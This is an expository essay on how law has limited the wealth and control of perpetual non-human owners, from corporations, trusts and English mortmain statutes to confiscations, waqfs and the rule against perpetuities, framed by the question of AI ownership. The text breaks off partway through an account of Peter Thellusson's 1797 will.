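# Legal limits on the wealth and power of non-human owners, from medieval mortmain law to AI

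## How a non-human owner can accumulate wealth without limit

A non-human owner is a body, such as a church, corporation, trust or foundation, that holds property apart from any one human's estate. It need never die, so in principle it can keep adding income to its capital for ever. For about eight centuries legislatures and courts, chiefly in England and the United States, have limited what these owners may hold, for how long and for what purpose, and how much control they may have over others. The same questions now arise about artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

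### Legal persons

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) explains that most legal systems recognise two kinds. Every human being is a natural person. Juridical persons (also called juristic or artificial persons) are entities to which a state has granted certain rights and duties. Companies are the most common, and religious and governmental bodies can have the same status. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) says that the law recognises natural persons, who already exist, but creates juridical ones. A legislature that creates an owner can also attach conditions to its existence.

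Chesterman counts temples in India and a river in New Zealand as truly non-human persons. Alexander and colleagues disagree about rivers, because a legislature cannot create or abolish a river merely by passing a law. They argue that the legal person is an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river. They also report that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has ruled on them.

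William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765) gives the classic reason for creating artificial persons, which is that rights die with the people who hold them. If a donor gives land for the support of learning to twenty scholars who have not incorporated, they and their successors must convey the land from hand to hand every time the membership changes. If someone attacks their privileges, it is unclear which of them has the right to defend the group. Incorporation makes the twenty and all their successors one person in law, "a person that never dies". Blackstone also explains that if a parish parson owned the church's land personally, it might pass to his heir when he died, and his creditors could pursue it. English law therefore treats the parson and his successors as a corporation with one member at a time.

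Chief Justice John Marshall of the United States Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), a dispute over who should govern a college in New Hampshire. He listed "immortality" among a corporation's most important properties because it spares the members those endless conveyances. He added that a corporation has only the properties its charter (the public grant that creates it) confers. Both writers treated perpetual life as a convenient way to keep property attached to a purpose. Perpetual life also permits perpetual growth, which neither writer was recommending.

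### How the property stays separate

Perpetual life would be worth little to an organisation if the personal creditors of its owners or managers could seize its assets. Hansmann and Kraakman (2000), in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, argue that preventing this is the one thing organisational law does that private contracts could not practicably do. On their account, a legal entity needs managers with authority to commit it to contracts, and a pool of assets that backs those contracts and is separate from the personal assets of its owners and managers.

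The separation works in both directions. Limited liability, the more familiar protection, means that a failed company's creditors cannot take a shareholder's house. Hansmann and Kraakman think the other protection matters more. If a shareholder becomes insolvent, the shareholder's creditors cannot take the company's factory. They can take the shares and the rights that come with them, but shareholders can generally seek liquidation only when at least a majority of them agree. In an ordinary partnership at will, a bankrupt partner's creditors can generally force the whole business into liquidation. The corporate rule does much to make it possible to pool capital from thousands of strangers, since none of them has to investigate the others' private debts.

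A trust achieves a similar result in a different way. The *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987*, which brought an international convention on trusts into United Kingdom law, describes a trust as an arrangement in which one person, the settlor, places assets under the control of a trustee for a beneficiary or a specified purpose. The trustee usually holds title, but the assets form a separate fund that the trustee's personal creditors cannot claim and that does not become part of the trustee's estate on bankruptcy or death. When one trustee dies, another takes over and the fund continues. *Functions of Trust Law* (Hansmann and Mattei, 1998) concludes that keeping the fund separate from the trustee's personal creditors is the trust's essential contribution. *Organizational Law As Commitment Device* (Ricks, 2016) describes this theory, which is also applied to corporations and partnerships, as the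 dominant view among business law scholars.

Charities and some private trusts have the strongest protection. In these private trusts, a beneficiary's creditors cannot claim even the beneficiary's own interest, so a beneficiary can go through bankruptcy and keep receiving benefits afterwards. A charitable fund has no shareholders who could sell out or vote to wind it up and take the proceeds. Under the convention, the law that governs a trust determines any limits on how long the trust may last and on its power to accumulate income. The convention also lets settlors choose that law, within limits, which gives them a reason to choose a lenient one.

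### What breaks up a human fortune

Death, division among heirs, consumption and inheritance tax all reduce private fortunes, but by different amounts. *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution* (Blanchet 2022) separates the factors affecting the wealth of the richest 1% of Americans since 1962. Between 1979 and 2019, their average wealth grew by 4.2% a year after inflation. Consumption reduced it by far the most, by 11.8% a year, about twice their combined capital income and capital gains. Demographic change, which includes deaths and the arrival of young adults who own very little, reduced it by 1.8% a year, while inheritances added 1.1%.

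The top 1% can spend this much and still grow richer as a group because its membership changes. Spending varies enormously among people of equal wealth, so some families fall out of the top 1% while others climb into it, and the group's average wealth rises even as many fortunes shrink. The exact percentage is uncertain because Blanchet infers consumption from changes in the wealth distribution, and the two household surveys he uses as a check give higher figures for the top 1%, one of them about double his. But the surveys do not support the idea that the rich barely touch their capital.

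Dividing estates among heirs can limit the concentration of wealth. *Inheritances, social classes, and wealth distribution* (Patrício and Araújo, 2021) presents a simple model of a society with a fixed stock of wealth, no earnings and no investment returns, in which parents split everything equally among their children. Wealth becomes somewhat concentrated because some families have fewer children than others. With a constant population and family sizes like those of developed countries, however, the distribution settles at a moderate Gini coefficient of about 0.3, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything. Larger fortunes become more common if people are more likely to marry within their own wealth class.

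Inheritance tax is weaker than its reputation suggests. A 2021 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, found that 24 of the 36 member countries it covered taxed inheritances, estates or gifts, and that these taxes raised an average of 0.5% of those countries' tax revenue in 2018. The OECD considers a well-designed inheritance tax an important tool against concentration, but notes that some of the reliefs mainly benefit the wealthiest households. Blanchet is more doubtful. In his simulations, freezing the American estate tax at its 1978 schedule makes virtually no difference to the distribution of wealth, and even a 100% tax on everything above $100,000 would lower the top 1%'s share by only 1.5 percentage points in the long run. Such a tax falls once in a generation, so fortunes have decades to grow before it is due again.

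A non-human owner escapes three of the four forces. It has no death to trigger an inheritance tax and no children to divide its property. It also has no household to support. A company still pays wages and may pay dividends, and a charity makes grants, but how much either spends beyond its running costs depends on its managers' decisions and the rules that bind them. A founder can write thrift into those rules. If Blanchet's ranking of the forces is right, this freedom from consumption is worth more to a non-human owner than freedom from inheritance tax. It is worth even more because the owner never dies, so no spendthrift heir takes over.

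### The arithmetic

Let s(0) be an owner's share of all wealth at the start. After t years the share is

s(t) = s(0) × ((1 + r) / (1 + g))^t

where r is the annual return the owner retains after spending and tax, and g is the annual growth of total wealth. Both rates must treat inflation in the same way. An endowment that earns 5% and spends 2% of its capital has an r of 3%.

At that rate, 1 million becomes about 19 million in 100 years, 369 million in 200 and 2.6 trillion in 500. The significance of these sums depends on how much everyone else's wealth has grown over the same period. In the table below, the same owner starts with 1 million out of a total of 1 billion, or 0.1%.

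| Years | Owner's wealth at a retained 3% | Share if total wealth grows 2% a year | Share if it grows 3% | Share if it grows 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 19 million | 0.27% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 200 | 369 million | 0.70% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 500 | 2.6 trillion | 13% | 0.1% | 0.0008% |

The owner's share of total wealth rises only if its own wealth grows faster (at rate r) than the total (at rate g). If the two rates are equal, the share stays the same, and if g is higher, the share eventually becomes negligible, even if the owner's wealth reaches trillions. A gap of one percentage point is enough to multiply the share about 130 times in five centuries. The share cannot keep growing at that pace forever, since it cannot exceed 100%. The owner's wealth is part of the total, so as its share becomes large, its growth pulls g up towards r.

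Other people's earnings are mainly what keeps g up. *A constraint on the dynamics of wealth concentration (2022)* shows that, in a broad class of models, average labour income must grow at least in proportion to average wealth to prevent concentration from increasing without end. Blanchet's simulations also suggest that faster growth limits concentration, though the effect is modest. In them, the top 1% would hold a share of wealth about 3 percentage points smaller if American growth after 1979 had matched its average for 1962 to 1978.

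In recent decades, r has exceeded g for the very rich as a group. According to the World Inequality Report 2026, the wealth of billionaires and of people with more than 100 million has grown by roughly 8% a year since the 1990s, nearly twice the rate for the poorer half of humanity. The richest 0.001% held almost 4% of the world's wealth in 1995 and now hold over 6%. Under the formula, a gap of about 1.4 percentage points a year would produce that rise in thirty years. But the members of these groups change, so it is possible that no single owner's wealth grew that fast for the whole period.

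A company can legally exist forever, but few last long. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues followed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009 in *The mortality of companies* (2015), and found that half of any group disappears in about a decade. An old company was roughly as likely to disappear in a given year as a young one. If that rate held for a century, about one company in a thousand would remain, although there are some signs in the data of more very long-lived firms than a constant rate implies. Yet the most common cause of disappearance, at 45%, was a merger or acquisition, while bankruptcy and liquidation together accounted for 8%. After a merger, the company's assets generally pass to another corporation, which can go on accumulating wealth, instead of being divided among human heirs.

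### Wealth and control

The formula measures wealth, which is the value of the assets an owner is entitled to benefit from. Control is the power to decide what happens to assets, and an owner can have a great deal of it with very little wealth. For example, if a company's founder holds 10% of the shares with ten votes each, and outside investors hold the other 90% with one vote each, the founder has 100 votes for every 90 of theirs and can outvote them all.

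Trusteeship separates control from benefit even further. Trustees may govern a vast fund that is worth nothing to them personally, while the beneficiaries enjoy the income and decide nothing. The Dartmouth case depended on this distinction. A New Hampshire law left the college its property but enlarged the board of trustees, let the state's executive appoint the new members, and created overseers who could control the board's most important acts. The existing trustees objected. Marshall accepted for the sake of argument that they had no beneficial interest to protect, but he held that the law transferred the whole power of governing the college, and the Court struck it down. A rule concerned only with who owned how much would not have prevented this transfer of power, because no asset had changed hands.

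### Six kinds of limit

Lawmakers have tried many ways of restraining non-human owners, and nearly all of them fall into six kinds.

- Limits on what an owner may hold put certain assets out of its reach, as the mortmain statutes did with land that would otherwise have passed to the church and other corporations.
- Limits on duration bring an arrangement to an end, or restrict how far ahead it can tie up property, and the best known is the rule against perpetuities.
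- Limits on purpose confine an owner to the activities that its charter or founding document names.
- Limits on size cap the capital, property or income that a single entity may have.
- Limits on control restrain an owner's power over markets or over other firms, however modest its own wealth may be.
- Limits on retaining income, which include payout rules and taxes, force money out of the entity each year and so reduce r directly.

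## Limits on land held by the church and other corporations, 1217 to 1960

The first limits English law placed on non-human owners restricted what land they could hold, and were aimed mainly at the church. In medieval England only the king owned land outright. A tenant held it from a lord, who might hold it from a higher lord, and so on up to the king. Each tenant owed his lord services, such as military service or rent. The lord also had rights that brought in money only at certain moments in a tenant's life, and these rights lost most of their value when the land was given to a monastery.

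### What a lord lost

The National Archives' *Magna Carta, 1225*, a translation of the version that Henry III issued in his own name, sets out several of these rights. When a tenant died, an adult heir paid the lord a sum called relief to take over the land. Relief was £100 for a whole barony and at most 100 shillings for a knight's fee, the holding that owed one knight's service. If the heir was under 21, the lord had wardship, meaning he ran the land and kept its reasonable revenues until the heir came of age. The king could sell a wardship, so it was valuable. If a tenant died without heirs, the land returned to the lord, which lawyers called escheat. A convicted felon's land also went to the lord, after the king had held it for a year and a day.

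A monastery never died, was never under age, never ran out of heirs and could not be a felon. An abbot's death did bring a payment of a kind to the abbey's patron, who had custody of the abbey until the monks had a new abbot. But the patron was usually the king or the founder's heir, and the lord of an outlying manor that the monks had just acquired got nothing.

Raban (1982), in *Mortmain Legislation and the English Church*, dates the landlords' complaints to the late twelfth century, when tenants were beginning to give land away as if they fully owned it and lords were losing the power to stop them. She stresses that the king, the great magnates and the lesser landlords all feared losing income to the church, but their problems differed in scale and they wanted different remedies. Townspeople also objected, because land given to the church might no longer be taxed locally. Gross, in *Mortmain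 in Medieval Boroughs*, argues that these local disputes influenced national legislation.

### From Magna Carta to the ban of 1279

The first English restrictions appeared in the 1217 reissue of Magna Carta and again in the 1225 version. One clause forbade a free man to give or sell so much land that he could no longer perform the services he owed for it. Another clause, as worded in 1225, prohibited a donor from giving land to a religious house and then taking it back as the house's tenant. An encyclopedia entry, *Mortmain*, describes the 1217 clause much more broadly, as a ban on transferring land to religious houses without a licence.

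The arrangement placed the abbey between the donor and his old lord. The donor went on farming the same land, but when he died his heir paid relief to the abbey instead of to the old lord. The abbey also collected any wardship or escheat. Under the charter such a gift was void and the land went to the old lord. A donor could still lawfully give land outright if he kept enough to support the services he owed.

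Edward I went much further in November 1279 with the Statute of Mortmain, also called *De viris religiosis* ("On men of religion"). In its preamble, translated in Fordham's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279*, the king complained that religious men had ignored an earlier rule against acquiring land without the lord's permission. Historians identify this rule with the Provisions of Westminster of 1259. He said the realm was therefore losing services meant for its defence and lords were losing their escheats. The statute prohibited anyone, "religious or other", from buying, selling or receiving land in any way that brought it into mortmain. It mentioned leases as well as gifts because, as Blackstone explains, religious houses had been taking leases of a thousand years or more.

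The penalty was forfeiture, and the lords who had lost income enforced it. The immediate lord had a year from the transfer to enter the land and keep it for himself. If he did nothing, the next lord up had six months, and so on up the chain. The king could take the land if every lord who was of age, in the country and out of prison had failed to act. He would then grant it to a new tenant who owed military service.

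In 1290 another statute, *Quia Emptores*, allowed free tenants to sell their land without their lord's consent, with the buyer becoming the lord's tenant in the seller's place. Parliament expressly excluded transfers into mortmain.

### How a licence worked

The 1279 statute contained no exceptions, yet in 1280, as Raban notes, the king granted the first of many licences to acquire land in spite of it. Under the procedure that soon developed, a royal official called an escheator received a writ ordering him to ask a local jury what harm the gift would do to the king or anyone else. The jurors reported the land's annual value, its lords, the services it owed and whether the donor had enough other land to keep meeting his obligations. If the king was satisfied, he issued a licence and his clerks copied it into the Patent Rolls, the register of royal grants. Blackstone traces the formal procedure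 to a statute of 1299 and adds that a later one required the consent of the lords between the donor and the king.

In *The Augustinian Canons in the Diocese of Worcester*, Nichols (2009) studied how the system affected eight houses of canons (priests living under a monastic rule) in the west of England, and a ninth with large estates there. He found that some licences covered a single acquisition, while general licences, which came into use early in the fourteenth century, let a house acquire land up to a set annual value, such as £10 or £20. A house with a general licence still needed approval for each piece of land, and the crown counted the land's value towards that limit.

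### Lawsuits and friends

An abbey could acquire land without a licence by suing for it. According to Blackstone, the abbey claimed an old title to land that the owner secretly wished to give it, and the owner offered no defence. The court then awarded the land to the abbey, which legally counted as recovering its own property rather than receiving a gift. Parliament responded in 1285 by requiring a jury to decide whether the abbey's title was real. If it was not, the land was forfeit, as under the 1279 statute.

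Courts were still holding these inquiries a century and a half later. A record published by Boston University School of Law describes one from 1442, in which a prior had won a manor after his opponent defaulted. The Court of Common Pleas first invited anyone who knew of a fraud to come forward, and nobody did. It then checked that each juror held land worth at least 40 shillings, favoured neither side and was not subject to the prior's power to seize goods for unpaid dues. The jury found that the prior had good title and had not colluded with anyone, and valued the small estate at 40 shillings a year.

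The "use", an early form of trust, was harder to stop. The donor transferred land to a few trusted friends, who promised to hold it for the benefit (the "use") of the abbey. The abbey took the income, but the friends were the legal owners, and since they were mortal men the land had not passed into mortmain. When some of the friends died, the survivors brought in new ones, so the land never had to pass to an heir who owed relief or might be under age. DeVine's *The Ecclesiastical Contributions to the Development and Enforcement of the English Feoffment to Uses* argues that uses grew out of the landholding nobility's wish to escape feudal burdens in general, including the mortmain ban and the rule against leaving land by will.

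A case from Lanthony Priory, near Gloucester, shows how close such friends could be. In 1456 a local landowner granted property to five men, the first of whom was the prior's brother. According to the next entry in the priory's register, the five were to create a title for the priory, which in return would say a daily mass for the donor's family. Nichols found no royal licence for the transfer. Five years earlier, one of the witnesses had been escheator of Gloucester, the official responsible for catching such arrangements.

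In 1391 Parliament gave anyone holding land for the use of a religious body until the following Michaelmas (29 September 1392) to obtain a licence or dispose of the land. Otherwise the king would take it. The same statute extended the mortmain rules to guilds and the governing bodies of towns, on the ground that they were as perpetual as religious bodies. From then on English law treated landholding by any owner that never died as a problem, whether or not the owner was religious. Later definitions of mortmain were similarly broad, and Catholic Answers' *Mortmain* (2019) quotes one that covers land held by "any corporation".

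### Whether the church stopped acquiring land

Historians do not know how much land the church held in 1279. Nichols repeats estimates of as much as a third in some parts of England. It is also unclear whether the church's holdings were growing, because large gifts of land had become rare well before the statute. By then monasteries were getting most of their new land by buying it, and Nichols reports Raban's view that some very large purchases in the 1270s may have helped to provoke the statute.

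The statute seems to have slowed the church's acquisition of land at first. The crown issued few licences in the first twenty years, and Raban takes this as good evidence of a real fall in acquisitions. Licences then became easy to get, and their number peaked in about 1335. All the larger houses in Nichols's study went on adding land, churches or both. Raban thinks that in the long run the law could at most have hastened a decline in gifts that had other causes. Donors increasingly came from lower down the social scale and had little land to spare, so they gave money and goods, which the statute did not restrict.

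The law's effect is easy to overstate. St Augustine's Abbey in Bristol gained almost no churches after the 1279 statute, but its acquisitions had largely stopped about a century earlier. Its surviving book of charters shows that it already had all its major churches by 1184.

Licences also record only what monasteries chose to declare. Jones (1975), in *The Crown, Three Benedictine Houses, and the Statute of Mortmain, 1279–1348*, compared the Patent Rolls with the property records of three wealthy abbeys and priories in the Fens of eastern England. Thorney Abbey, one of the three, evaded the law scores of times, and undeclared land made up a sizeable minority of all it acquired in those seventy years. Jones rejects Raban's view that such evasions were too few to make the licences misleading. In her later book, Raban accepts that doubts remain about how thoroughly the crown enforced the law,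 and that historians have measured evasion at only a few houses. She also warns that the licences can support only the simplest statistics, since any count depends on arbitrary decisions about what to include. The early slowdown is therefore fairly well supported, but nobody can say how much land the ban kept out of the church's hands.

### A rule that outlived its reason

By 1540 Henry VIII had closed the monasteries, and in 1660 Parliament abolished wardship and the other main burdens of military tenure. By then the original reasons for the mortmain rules had largely disappeared, but the rules lasted another 300 years.

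After the revolution of 1688, lawyers doubted whether the king could still exempt anyone from a statute. In 1696 Parliament confirmed that he could grant exemptions from the mortmain statutes. The reason it gave was that it would be "a great hinderance to Learning" if people could not endow colleges and schools (*Statutes of the Realm*, British History Online). According to Blackstone, the new licences were valid whoever the land's lord was, so lords other than the king lost their veto.

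Parliament passed the Mortmain Act of 1736 because it was now worried about dying people who gave their land to charity and disinherited their families. Under the Act, a gift of land to charity was valid only if the donor made it by a deed before two witnesses, at least twelve months before death, and registered the deed in the Court of Chancery within six months. The gift had to take effect at once and be irrevocable. A person could no longer leave land to charity by will, although Parliament exempted Oxford and Cambridge universities, their colleges, and the scholars of Eton, Winchester and Westminster. The Act applied to charitable trusts even if all the trustees were human beings, so "mortmain" now covered land tied to a permanent purpose as well as land owned by a corporation. A donor could still leave money to charity by will, provided the charity did not have to spend it on land.

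Parliament gradually gave up most of these limits. The Companies Act of 1862 allowed ordinary business companies to hold land without a licence, though a company formed for charity, religion, art or science needed official permission to hold more than two acres. An Act of 1888 gathered the old rules into one statute and kept forfeiture as the penalty for an unlicensed transfer to a corporation. In 1891 Parliament again allowed people to leave land to charity by will, but the charity generally had to sell it within a year of the donor's death. This solved the original problem, because the charity kept the value of the land and the land went back on the market.

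The *Charities Act 1960* repealed what was left of the mortmain laws. It also protected existing owners by barring anyone from using those laws to challenge a title if the person in possession when the Act passed held the land in accordance with that title. After nearly seven centuries, there were probably old breaches that nobody wanted to litigate.

### Confiscation instead of restriction

Some governments confiscated land from perpetual owners instead of limiting what they could add, and England did both. In 1535 Henry VIII's commissioners valued the church's property, and the next year Parliament dissolved the religious houses with incomes below £200 a year. Of the nine houses in Nichols's study, two had already disappeared, three had incomes below £200 and four had more. The larger houses surrendered one by one, and the last closed in 1540. The crown took the land and had disposed of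 more than half of it by Henry's death in 1547, largely to pay for wars. Lanthony Priory went to Arthur Porter, a great-nephew of the prior in the 1456 case.

The closures accomplished in about four years what the mortmain statutes had failed to do in more than 250. In *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (2021), Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer compared parishes that had contained monastic land with parishes that had not. Parishes that had contained monastic land later had more gentry, more agricultural innovation and more industry, which the economists attribute to the creation of a market in land. This finding concerns the later use of the land, not whether the seizure was fair to the monks or to the poor people they had supported. Some of the property went to new perpetual owners, such as cathedrals and Oxford and Cambridge colleges.

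Mexico began with compulsory sale. The Ley Lerdo of June 1856, named after the finance minister Miguel Lerdo de Tejada, ordered church and civil corporations to sell nearly all the real estate that they did not use directly for their own work. Sitting tenants had three months to buy. The law set the price by treating the annual rent as a 6% return, so a house that rented for 60 pesos a year cost 1,000. A tenant without savings could owe the corporation the price and pay 6% interest, which equaled the old rent. The corporations could lend out the proceeds or buy shares in businesses, but they could not buy land again. The aim was to put land on the market, and on paper the church lost none of its wealth.

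The church resisted, civil war followed, and in 1859 Benito Juárez's government confiscated the church's property outright. The law also harmed Indigenous villages, which its supporters had seldom mentioned. It applied to perpetual owners in general, and the villages counted as corporations because they held land in common, even though they were in no position to dominate anyone. Over the following decades, many of these communities were broken up and lost fields to large estates and speculators.

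The waqf is the main Islamic form of perpetual endowment. A founder dedicates property, traditionally land or buildings, to a purpose such as a mosque, a school, a fountain or the support of the founder's descendants. A caretaker manages the property according to the founding deed. Timur Kuran (2001), in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law*, argues that the waqf became popular because it protected wealth from rulers, who could seize a merchant's property fairly easily but hesitated to take property considered sacred. The founder could also serve as caretaker, draw a salary and employ relatives, so the family kept some of the benefit. In exchange, the public received services that the state did not provide.

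Kuran believes the waqf's drawback was its rigidity. The deed bound every later caretaker, who in principle could not change the purpose, merge the endowment with others or move its capital to a better use. Unlike a European corporation, a waqf was also not a self-governing legal person whose members could change its rules. As the economy changed, more and more property was tied to purposes chosen by people long dead, and Kuran considers this one reason the Middle East fell behind western Europe.

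Other historians' work suggests that waqfs were more flexible in practice than their deeds. Judges could approve the exchange of one property for another, and caretakers granted very long leases that tenants could sell or pass on. Jon Mandaville's *Usurious Piety* (1979) describes Ottoman endowments of cash, which was lent at interest despite fierce religious objections. Kuran accepts that such adjustments happened but argues that they were slow and costly, since each one might need a judge's approval. Europe also had many rigid endowments, yet it still grew rich. The evidence for Kuran's claim that binding property to a fixed purpose was costly is stronger than the evidence for his claim that this explains why a whole region fell behind.

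Modern states eventually took over many waqfs. Egypt, for example, abolished family waqfs in 1952. Sacred status had protected this property for centuries, but it did little to stop a government determined to take it.

### What the licences did to the ban

Confiscation is drastic and usually needs a political crisis. The English licence was the moderate alternative, and historians disagree about its purpose. Theodore Plucknett, a legal historian whom Raban quotes, thought gifts to the church continued much as before but that "from every gift the king took such toll as he could get". Raban sees little sign that Edward I intended to raise money in 1279, although later kings certainly did. The early record supports her view, since a king who wanted fees would hardly have issued so few licences in the first two decades.

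Nichols found no consistent scale of licence fees in the fourteenth century, when many licences carried no recorded charge. St Augustine's in Bristol paid 40 shillings for permission to acquire 200 acres worth 2 shillings a year, a fee equal to twenty years' income. Lanthony Priory received permission to take over three parish vicarages because it had lent the king money. By the sixteenth century, according to Raban, a licence generally cost about three years' income from the land. Since land sold for around twenty years' income, the licence was in effect a tax of about 15% on the price, which a rich abbey could afford.

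The penalties were not much of a deterrent either. An abbey that acquired land illegally was supposed to lose it, and sometimes did. Kenilworth Priory bought the manor of Wolston without a licence, and by 1428 the king had seized it and was collecting £12 a year from it. But Cirencester Abbey, by far the worst offender in Nichols's study, made more than 130 illegal acquisitions, paid £234 in fines and kept everything. One of those fines was £20 for taking over a parish church without permission, the same amount that Cirencester and Kenilworth each paid on other occasions to do so legally. At those prices, an abbey had little reason to ask first, especially since an illegal acquisition might go unnoticed.

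General licences worked rather better as a limit because they capped the annual value of the land a house could acquire, although only 33 of the 781 that the crown granted between 1309 and 1377 carried a fee. Crowland Abbey received an allowance of £20 a year in 1327 and did not use it up until 1398, and Jones found that the allowances of Thorney Abbey and Spalding Priory lasted between 62 and 79 years. The crown often deducted more from an allowance than the land's official value, perhaps because it suspected that juries were setting the values too low. But these figures cover only declared land, and at Thorney a good deal was undeclared. Most of the allowances ran out in 1391 and 1392, just as Parliament was forcing religious houses to license the land that their friends held for them, so some of the "new" acquisitions had probably been theirs for years.

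The exceptions changed who benefited from the law. The 1279 statute gave the land to the lord who had lost income, so he had a strong reason to enforce it. Under the licensing system, the king collected the fee and the lord had at most a right to object, which Parliament took away in 1696. The king gained more by charging for a transfer than by stopping it. A licensed exception can still limit an owner's growth if it has a fixed cap and the penalty for breaking the rule is clearly greater than the cost of obeying it. The English crown often set a cap but rarely imposed such a penalty.

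## Limits on how long trusts can tie up and accumulate property, from 1682

The mortmain laws dealt with owners that never died, such as abbeys. Many human landowners wanted to keep their land in the family just as permanently, and their lawyers kept finding ways to arrange it. Two English rules eventually set limits. The rule against perpetuities, which began with a case in 1682, restricts how long a donor can leave it uncertain who will own property. The rule against accumulations, which Parliament enacted in 1800, restricts how long a donor can make trustees add income to capital instead of paying it out.

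### Entails and how owners escaped them

A statute of 1285, *De Donis Conditionalibus* ("On conditional gifts"), let a donor give land to a man "and the heirs of his body". Lawyers call this an entail, or fee tail. Each holder had the land for life, and it then went to his eldest child (in some entails, his eldest son), and so on until the line died out. A holder could sell the use of the land, but the buyer lost it when the holder died.

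By the fifteenth century much of England's land was entailed, according to Cronan's history of entails, *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*. A family short of money could not sell one field to pay for repairs to the rest. A lender who took entailed land as security could lose that security when the borrower died. Each holder was in effect a tenant for life, so he had little reason to pay for improvements that would outlast him.

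Courts let landholders escape an entail through a sham lawsuit called a common recovery. Suppose John holds entailed land and wants to own it outright. A friend sues him, claiming a better title. John replies that a third man guaranteed his title and calls on that man to defend it. The third man fails to do so, and the court awards the land outright to the friend, who hands it back to John. In theory John's heirs can claim land of equal value from the third man, but John has deliberately chosen someone who owns none. Judges made clear in 1472 that this worked. Parliament had acted against similar lawsuits that abbeys used to acquire land, but judges tolerated this kind, which put land back on the market.

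Landowners responded with the strict settlement. A common recovery required an adult who held the entail and was in possession of the land, so lawyers arranged for no one to meet all these conditions. When the eldest son married, he exchanged his future entail for a right to the land during his lifetime only, and the entail went to his unborn sons. The family repeated this a generation later. A son could refuse, wait for his father to die, and then use a common recovery to take the land outright, but family expectations usually kept the arrangement going. Land could stay in one family for centuries this way, but only if each generation agreed.

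### From the Duke of Norfolk's Case to Gray's rule

Some devices did not need anyone's agreement. One was a gift to a son for life, then to a grandson for life, and so on down the generations, but the courts cut this short in the 1580s. They had more trouble with shifting gifts, in which property belongs to one person until some event happens and then passes automatically to another. After a 1620 decision, the present holder could not destroy the other person's interest. If the event could happen at any time in the future, the land could remain subject to that interest for ever, so the courts needed a time limit.

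In the Duke of Norfolk's Case, the English courts began to limit how long an owner could tie up property. The Earl of Arundel's eldest son, Thomas, had a mental disability. The earl arranged for some land to go to his second son, Henry, but to shift to a younger son, Charles, if Henry inherited Thomas's share. Thomas died childless, Henry inherited his share and kept both, and Charles sued. In 1682 Lord Nottingham, the Lord Chancellor, decided for Charles. He held that the shift was valid because it had to happen, if at all, within the lifetime of someone already alive when the earl made the arrangement.

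This left open how far beyond a lifetime a donor could tie up property. In 1736 a court allowed a further 21 years, the time a child needed to come of age, and an 1833 decision settled the period. John Chipman Gray, a property scholar at Harvard, gave the rule its standard wording in 1886: "No interest is good unless it must vest, if at all ..."

An interest vests when it becomes certain to belong to an identified person, even if that person has to wait to enjoy it. If a man leaves a house "to my wife for life, then to my daughter Ann", Ann's interest vests at his death, although she cannot move in until her mother dies. The rule does not limit her wait, because it applies only while there is doubt about who will get the property or whether anyone will.

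### The rule applied to two gifts

Suppose a man's will leaves property in trust "to my son for life, then to his children who reach 21". The son is alive when his father dies, so he is a life in being. All the son's children will be born by the time he dies, except any conceived but not yet born, for whom the law allows the months of pregnancy. Even a child born on the day the son dies will either reach 21 or die within 21 years. Every child's interest must therefore vest or fail by the deadline, so the gift is valid.

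If the age were 25 instead of 21, the gift to the children would be void from the start, because it could take effect too late. The son might have a daughter after his father's death, and he and everyone else who was alive when his father died might then die while she is a baby. She would reach 25 about 24 years later. The son would keep the property for life, and afterwards it would go back to his father's estate.

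The common law treats a gift to a group as a single gift, so all the children lose it, even one who was already 25 when the grandfather died. If the son had died before the grandfather, the gift at 25 would have been valid, because the son could have had no more children and all his children would themselves have been lives in being.

### Why the test uses human lives and remote possibilities

The usual explanation for measuring the period by lives is that it matches what a donor can sensibly judge. Sitkoff (2005), in *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*, writes that the period lets a donor provide for anyone he might have known and then for the next generation until it grows up. Pratt (2021), in *Reconstruing Future Conditionality in English Jurisprudence*, argues instead that the rule was about certainty of cause and effect and was never a compromise over social policy. On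 his theory, an uncertain interest is valid only if one living person's death is bound to settle it within 21 years. This may describe the logic of the test well, but the usual explanation better accounts for the choice of 21 years, since 21 was then the age of majority.

The people whose lives measure the period need no connection to the property. Lawyers often choose a large and well-documented family, so that someone in it is likely to live a long time. In 2023 the Walt Disney Company signed an agreement restricting the powers of a local government district in Florida. If a perpetual term turned out to be invalid, the agreement was to last until 21 years after the death of the last descendant of King Charles III who was alive when the parties signed it. A company's own existence cannot measure the period because it might never end. If no human life is relevant, the period is 21 years.

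Common-law courts judged a gift at the outset, considering only what might happen. This let them say at once who owned the property, without waiting decades to find out. But the results could be absurd. Courts assumed that a woman of 85 might have another child. They also assumed that an elderly married man might lose his wife and marry someone not yet born, so a gift to whichever of his children were alive when his widow died could fail. In 1961 the Supreme Court of California held that a lawyer who accidentally broke the rule when drafting a will had not committed malpractice. Many legislatures later told courts to wait and see what actually happened, as Parliament did in 1964.

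The rule affects when a trust ends only indirectly, by identifying the owners, who can then end it. Under an English decision of 1841, adult beneficiaries who all agree can end a trust and divide the property. Under a stricter American decision of 1889, they cannot do so if it would defeat an important purpose of the donor. But Sitkoff says that once the perpetuities period has passed, the donor's wishes can no longer stop them.

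Even so, the rule lets a donor tie up property for decades. Wellington Burt, a Michigan timber magnate who died in 1919, allowed his family only small sums until 21 years after the death of the last grandchild born in his lifetime. She died in 1989, and his heirs shared roughly $100 million in 2011.

### Peter Thellusson's will

The rule against perpetuities did not stop a donor from letting a fund grow untouched until the deadline. Peter Thellusson, a banker and merchant from a Genevan family who settled in England in 1760, tried to do this. A substantial part of his fortune came from slavery, according to English Heritage's *History of Brodsworth Hall*, which covers the Yorkshire estate he bought in 1791. He lent money to slave traders and plantation owners, insured slave ships and invested in London sugar refineries.

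He died in 1797, leaving land that produced about £5,000 a year and more than £600,000 of other property. In his will, he put most of this in trust and told the trustees to add all the income to the fund until the last of his nine surviving male descendants died. The fund would then go to the eldest male descendants living at that time, so the nine themselves would never receive any of it.

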